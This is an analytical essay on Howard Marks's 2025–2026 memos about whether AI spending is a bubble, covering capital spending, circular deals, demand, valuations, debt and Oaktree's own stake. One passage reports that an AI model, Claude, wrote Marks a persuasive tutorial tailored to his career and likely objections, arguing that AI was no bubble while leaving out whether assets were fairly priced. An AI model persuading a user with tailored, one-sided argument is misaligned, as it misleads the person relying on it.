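Marks ends the December memo with advice he repeats in February. Since nobody can be certain whether AI is a bubble, he says no one should go all-in without acknowledging the risk of ruin, or stay all-out and risk missing a great technological step forward. He recommends "a moderate position, applied with selectivity and prudence".

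Marks's warning against going all-in follows from his argument, because investors who lose everything have nothing left to invest in the recovery, even if they were right about the technology.

Marks's case against staying out is weaker. Missing a gain isn't as bad as ruin, and people who own no AI shares can still use AI, just as people who never owned shares in a car company could drive. He also writes that bubbles usually end in losses for those who fuel them and that later buyers may get the assets cheaply, which are both reasons to wait.

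Uncertainty alone doesn't justify even a small bet. Suppose a gambler can repeat many times a bet that either triples the stake or loses it. If the chance of winning is 40%, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if they stake 10% of it each time. If the chance is 30%, the best stake is nothing. A moderate position therefore makes sense as an investment only if the odds are favourable, and Marks says nobody can yet know whether AI infrastructure will earn an adequate return. Phillips (2026) reports in *Howard Marks* that in June 2026 Marks described buying AI shares as closer to speculating than to analytical investing.

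Marks's fear about jobs suggests a better reason to own some AI shares, though he doesn't make this argument himself. If AI takes over someone's work, the companies that supply the AI may do very well, so a small holding in them could act as insurance. Insurance can be worth having even if it loses a little money on average. But this insurance won't pay out if competition passes the gains to customers instead of shareholders.

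The meaning of "moderate" is also unclear. Marks notes that AI shares have produced the vast majority of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Someone with an ordinary index fund already owns a lot of these shares, so taking a moderate position might mean selling some.

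## Does AI capital spending fit the pattern?

In December 2025, Marks expected AI to follow the pattern of the railways and the internet. If the enthusiasm for it produced no bubble of the historical kind, he wrote, "that will be a first." But he did not call AI a bubble. He had no doubt that investors were exuberant, but he thought that virtually no one could say whether the exuberance was irrational and that it would take years to find out.

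Marks's rule draws on technologies that people remember partly because their booms ended in crashes. Goetzmann and colleagues found that an industry's share prices on average levelled off after a boom instead of collapsing, although their study covered every kind of industry. Marks allows for exceptions, recalling the investor John Templeton's remark that things really are different 20% of the time. But he adds that people who act on this belief tend to make it false, for example by building too many data centres because they are convinced that overbuilding is impossible.

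Marks lists how each side compares AI with the internet bubble. Sceptics point to a technology that is supposed to change the world, speculative behaviour, the fear of missing out, circular deals, special-purpose vehicles and first funding rounds of $1 billion or more. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab, for example, raised $2 billion without releasing a product or telling investors what it planned to build. Supporters reply that AI already has a billion users and strong demand, its main companies are established and profitable, their shares trade at reasonable multiples of earnings, and newly listed shares aren't doubling on their first day.

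The supporters' list is a better answer to fears about share prices than to fears about spending, because a profitable company with sensibly priced shares can still build twice as many data centres as it needs.

The spending has grown a great deal since that memo. Fortune's October 2026 report *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* said that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's December report *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

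### Money that goes round

Some of the AI industry's revenue comes from its companies paying each other. Marks recalls that in the 1990s, owners of optical fibre bought capacity from each other so that both could report profits, and equipment makers lent network operators the money to buy their equipment. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys or leases Nvidia's chips. Marks cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such deals would supply 15% of Nvidia's sales in 2026. OpenAI had also committed $1.4 trillion to other companies in the industry, though it said it had ways to back out.

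In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and a $7 billion profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the profit is real. If the lab fails, the chipmaker has given away chips that cost it $3 billion and lost a customer.

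Circular deals can be legitimate, but they make demand look more independent than it is. By November 2026 Marks was asking whether these deals were on normal commercial terms or whether suppliers were subsidising buyers to protect their market share, according to 网易's *霍华德·马克斯：一个外行对AI的思考* (2026), a Chinese summary of his memo. 董's *霍华德·马克斯：如果所有人都在谈论泡沫，那么泡沫可能还没破* reports market strategist Michael O'Rourke's view that some chip purchases wouldn't happen without the chipmakers' money.

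### Real demand and a possible glut

In February 2026, Marks still saw no reason to think that the rush to build would waste less capital than earlier ones, but he had become more impressed by demand. More of the money was now going into inference (running models for users) than into training. He considered spending on training speculative because companies built models in the hope that customers would come. Spending on inference meets existing demand, and he wrote that the resulting revenue growth was "validating the capex."

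That is too strong, for a reason Marks himself gives. A shortage today doesn't rule out a glut later, because demand may slow and companies have many more data centres on the way. If customers want 100 units of computing capacity and only 80 exist, every unit is busy. Builders might respond by raising supply to 240 units in two years. If demand grows by 75% a year, it reaches 306 units by then and the shortage continues. If it grows by 40% a year, it reaches 196, and 44 units sit idle even though demand has almost doubled.

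The shortage argument also came from an interested party. Marks took it from a 10,000-word tutorial by Claude, an AI model whose maker, Anthropic, earns money from inference. Fortune (2026) warned in March that the tutorial was persuasive partly because Claude had tailored it to Marks's name, career and likely objections. Marks did notice that Claude had argued AI wasn't a bubble because the technology and the demand were real, without addressing whether AI assets were appropriately priced, and Claude acknowledged the omission.

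Real demand can also be insecure. A start-up that spends its investors' money on AI needs computing power, but it will stop buying when the funding stops. Marks says that the chain of revenue must end with users who get real economic value, and that it increasingly did. 金融界's *霍华德·马克斯谈美股回调* (2026), a Chinese transcript of an interview with the broadcaster CNBC, reports that in October he passed on an estimate that S&P 500 companies spent only about 0.1% of their combined revenue on computing power for AI. Most big companies have hardly started, so there is a lot of room for growth, but a few heavy users account for most of the demand.

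Marks wrote in February that people would know in ten years whether profits had justified the enthusiasm. Most of the chips bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then, so the answer will come too late to guide decisions about buying them.

### A nervous market

Marks sounded calmer in the autumn. In mid-October 2026, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% in a week. He told Bloomberg that he didn't think the market had reached a true bubble, in which investors are oblivious to risk. He reportedly argued that people who constantly ask whether there is a bubble are likely to behave with some restraint. He did see a fear of missing out, and he found the evidence on recklessness mixed.

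Valuations gave him some support. The five largest technology companies in the S&P 500 traded at about 23 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with about 65 times just before the peak in 2000. But that ratio depends on the earnings forecast being right. If a $230 share is expected to earn $10 but earns only $5, the buyer has paid 46 times earnings instead of 23. Another measure, which divides the price of the whole index by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, stood at about 41, close to the 44 it reached in 1999. That measure can make a fast-growing company look too expensive, because it includes years when the company was much smaller.

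Part of recent profits also came from the boom. Alphabet and Amazon recorded $151 billion of gains on their shareholdings in a single quarter of 2026, mainly on Anthropic and on SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, according to 观点地产网's *橡树资本马克斯发表AI投资备忘录 全球AI债务发行已近6000亿美元* (2026). Counting such gains as ordinary earnings makes the two companies' shares look cheaper than they are.

The October argument fits Marks's definition of a bubble as a state of mind, but it fits the December memo less well. Marks opens that memo by noting that the news was full of fears about a bubble. If widespread worry is reassuring, it should have reassured him then. Worry also didn't prevent the dot-com bubble. Alan Greenspan, then head of America's central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before the peak. People can also worry and buy anyway. Jim Paulsen, a veteran investor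 whom 董 quotes, said it seems almost foolish to give up technology shares, because they keep beating the market.

Marks's distinction between how investors behave and how companies behave offers one way to reconcile the two positions. Nervous investors may be keeping share prices reasonable while companies overbuild. *AI類股接連下挫、華爾街頻喊泡沫 投資大師馬克斯不認同* (黃, 2026) likewise reports that Marks wants people to judge the technology's prospects separately from the price they pay.

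Marks wrote in December that it takes the hysteria of a bubble to compress decades of building into a few years. But if there was no true bubble in October 2026, then four companies managed to spend up to $740 billion in a year without one. They could do so because their older businesses make a lot of money. Most railway and internet companies had no such income. The case for tolerating a mania is weaker when companies can pay for so much of the building themselves.

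On 30 October, when the Nasdaq was down almost 3% at one point, Marks told CNBC that such setbacks were healthy because the worst bubbles form when people believe that nothing can fail. He compared AI to a nine-inning baseball game in its third inning. Asked whether AI was a bubble, he said that the technology was real but that he didn't know whether companies were spending too much or investors were paying too much. 新浪财经's *橡树资本：AI狂热降温，当前转变属于健康调整* (2026) reports him saying that investors had begun to think more and take more care. If manias speed up building, as he argues, more careful investors should slow it down, though he doesn't draw that conclusion.

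Duprey (2026) points out in *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* that a lower price isn't necessarily a bargain. If a share falls from $100 to $80 while its expected earnings fall from $5 to $3, the ratio of its price to expected earnings rises from 20 to almost 27.

Marks returned to the bubble question in the memo of 11 November. He asked Claude how predictable AI was. Claude rated the predictability of the technology's direction at six or seven out of ten, and that of the size, speed and ownership of the profits at about two. Marks again declined to say whether the spending or the share prices were excessive. 网易 reports that he repeated a line he had quoted in December, that believers need no proof and unbelievers will accept none. 网易's summary discusses at length who might profit from AI but doesn't mention any benefit from bubbles.

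### What would be left

If AI turns out to be an inflection bubble, its lasting benefit depends on what survives the crash. Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, and they age much faster than the building around them. In a hypothetical $1 billion data centre, the chips cost $600 million and last six years, while the building, power supply and cooling system cost $400 million and last thirty. To earn a 10% annual return, the owner needs about $180 million a year after running costs, with about $138 million from the chips and $42 million from the rest. If better chips make the first set worthless after three years, the owner needs about $284 million a year.

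If the four companies' $740 billion all went into data centres like this one, a single year's spending would have to earn about $133 billion a year. That figure is somewhat too high, because some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Still, it is more than two and a half times OpenAI's annual revenue, which also has to cover OpenAI's other costs.

New owners could use the buildings after a bust, as happened with railway routes, but they would soon have to buy new chips. The power infrastructure may be more useful. Marks told CNBC that people were talking about three to ten times as much AI infrastructure within a few years, and he wondered where they would find three to ten times the electricity. If the boom funds power stations and grid connections in the right places, homes and factories could use them whatever happens to AI. But if power remains the bottleneck,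 companies will build less of everything, including the things that might have outlasted a crash.

Know-how could last even longer. Ben Thompson counts the "cognitive capacity" that a bubble builds up among its main benefits, and this fits AI well, because knowledge gained from using chips can outlast them. In the February memo, Marks quotes OpenAI's statement that early versions of its GPT-5.3-Codex model helped to debug the training of the finished one. The chips that ran those early versions will soon be scrap, but the later model exists partly because of them. A bankrupt lab's models and methods could also survive, since copying a model costs very little. This makes AI a better candidate for a useful bubble than the short life of its chips suggests. It doesn't much help whoever paid for the chips, though, because rivals can benefit from the knowledge too.

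### Borrowed money

Companies at first funded AI mostly from their profits, but by late 2025 these were no longer enough. Marks cites a JPMorgan estimate that the whole build-out would cost $5 trillion, when the five biggest spenders had about $350 billion in the bank. In the first ten months or so of 2026, companies around the world issued almost $600 billion of AI-related debt, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Marks's November memo. About $400 billion of this was issued in the American market for investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, and it made up more than a fifth of the new debt in that market.

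Marks writes that uncertainty usually ruled out debt in past technological revolutions. But railway and fibre-network companies borrowed heavily, and many went bankrupt. Debt may make AI more like those booms, which left useful infrastructure behind and ruined many lenders.

Oracle, Meta and Alphabet have sold thirty-year bonds to pay for AI. Marks asks whether it is prudent to accept thirty years of technological uncertainty for a yield only slightly above that of Treasury bonds. Meta's and Alphabet's bonds yielded at most one percentage point more. If lenders recover 40% of their money in a default, an extra point a year compensates them for a default risk of about one in sixty each year, or roughly 40% over thirty years. That margin seems ample for Alphabet, which can repay its bonds from advertising even if its data centres earn less than expected. It would be much less reassuring for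 a company that had only the data centres and would have to replace the chips four times before the bonds fell due.

Special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) can leave lenders in that position. To build a $10 billion data centre, a cloud company might put $600 million into a new company, find partners to put in $1.4 billion, and have the new company borrow the other $8 billion. Because the cloud company owns only 30% of the new company, it can leave the $8 billion off its own books. It then rents the data centre, and the rent repays the lenders. Marks says this is essentially a way to make it look as though a company doesn't have the debt. The lenders usually know what they are buying, but their claim is weaker than a claim on the cloud company itself. 网易 notes that some data-centre leases let the tenant leave early. If the cloud company can leave after five years and the loan runs for twenty, the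 lenders may need to find another tenant for the last fifteen.

O'Leary objects to such lending because interest from the winner can't make up for the losers. For example, suppose that nine of ten AI companies fail and one succeeds. An investor who puts $10 million into the shares of each company doubles the original $100 million if the winner's shares rise twentyfold. A lender who lends $10 million to each for a year at 10% gets $11 million from the winner. If the lender also recovers 30% from each of the others, that adds $27 million, for a total of $38 million. To avoid a loss on these terms, the lender needs nine of the ten companies to survive.

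O'Leary adds that the choice between debt and equity doesn't matter if the eventual winner isn't among the ten, since the investor gets nothing either way. That is slightly overstated, because in the same example only the shareholder would get nothing, and the lender would still recover $30 million.

Some AI loans don't depend on picking the winner. Marks argues in the November memo that lending to a data centre with a long lease requires fewer correct judgements than buying shares in an AI lab. The lender must judge the tenant's credit, the contract, the power supply and what the building will be worth at the end. If the lender has a 90% chance of being right about each, and the four are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 66%. That is far better than the 13% Marks gets for four judgements at 60%, but still below the almost 88% that the lender in the ten-company example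 needed.

Heavy borrowing can also cost people who have nothing to do with AI. Marks estimates that AI may need an average of $1 trillion of new capital a year, much of it debt, and worries that companies willing to borrow at almost any interest rate will push up rates for everyone, including governments. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point would cost someone with a $400,000 variable-rate mortgage about $1,000 a year.

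### Oaktree's own stake

In the December memo, Marks disclosed that his firm, Oaktree, had made a few investments in data centres, and that its parent company, Brookfield, was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure with money from Nvidia among others. If Brookfield's projects use large numbers of Nvidia's chips, the fund will have some of the circularity that worries him elsewhere in the boom.

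Marks told CNBC that people who want to invest in AI should probably buy shares, which at least offer a large gain if things go well. When the interviewer pointed out that Oaktree is mainly a lender, Marks replied that it takes part only in special cases, chiefly data centres, and looks for places where it is hard to build too many. He also distinguished these long-term projects from their tenants, the young companies that rent out AI computing power. But data centres depend on their tenants' rent, which weakens the distinction. 黃 reports that investors were already worried about one such company, CoreWeave, whose bonds had fallen in price that month.

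These investments give Marks a reason to stress scarce power and well-chosen sites, which Oaktree and Brookfield can offer. But Oaktree can also profit from a crash. 龙 recounts in *霍华德·马克斯：AI改变了我的判断* how Oaktree raised $11 billion in 2007 and 2008 to buy the debt of troubled companies. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Oaktree invested about $450 million a week for fifteen weeks. If too many data centres go up and their owners can't repay their loans, Oaktree could be among the buyers.
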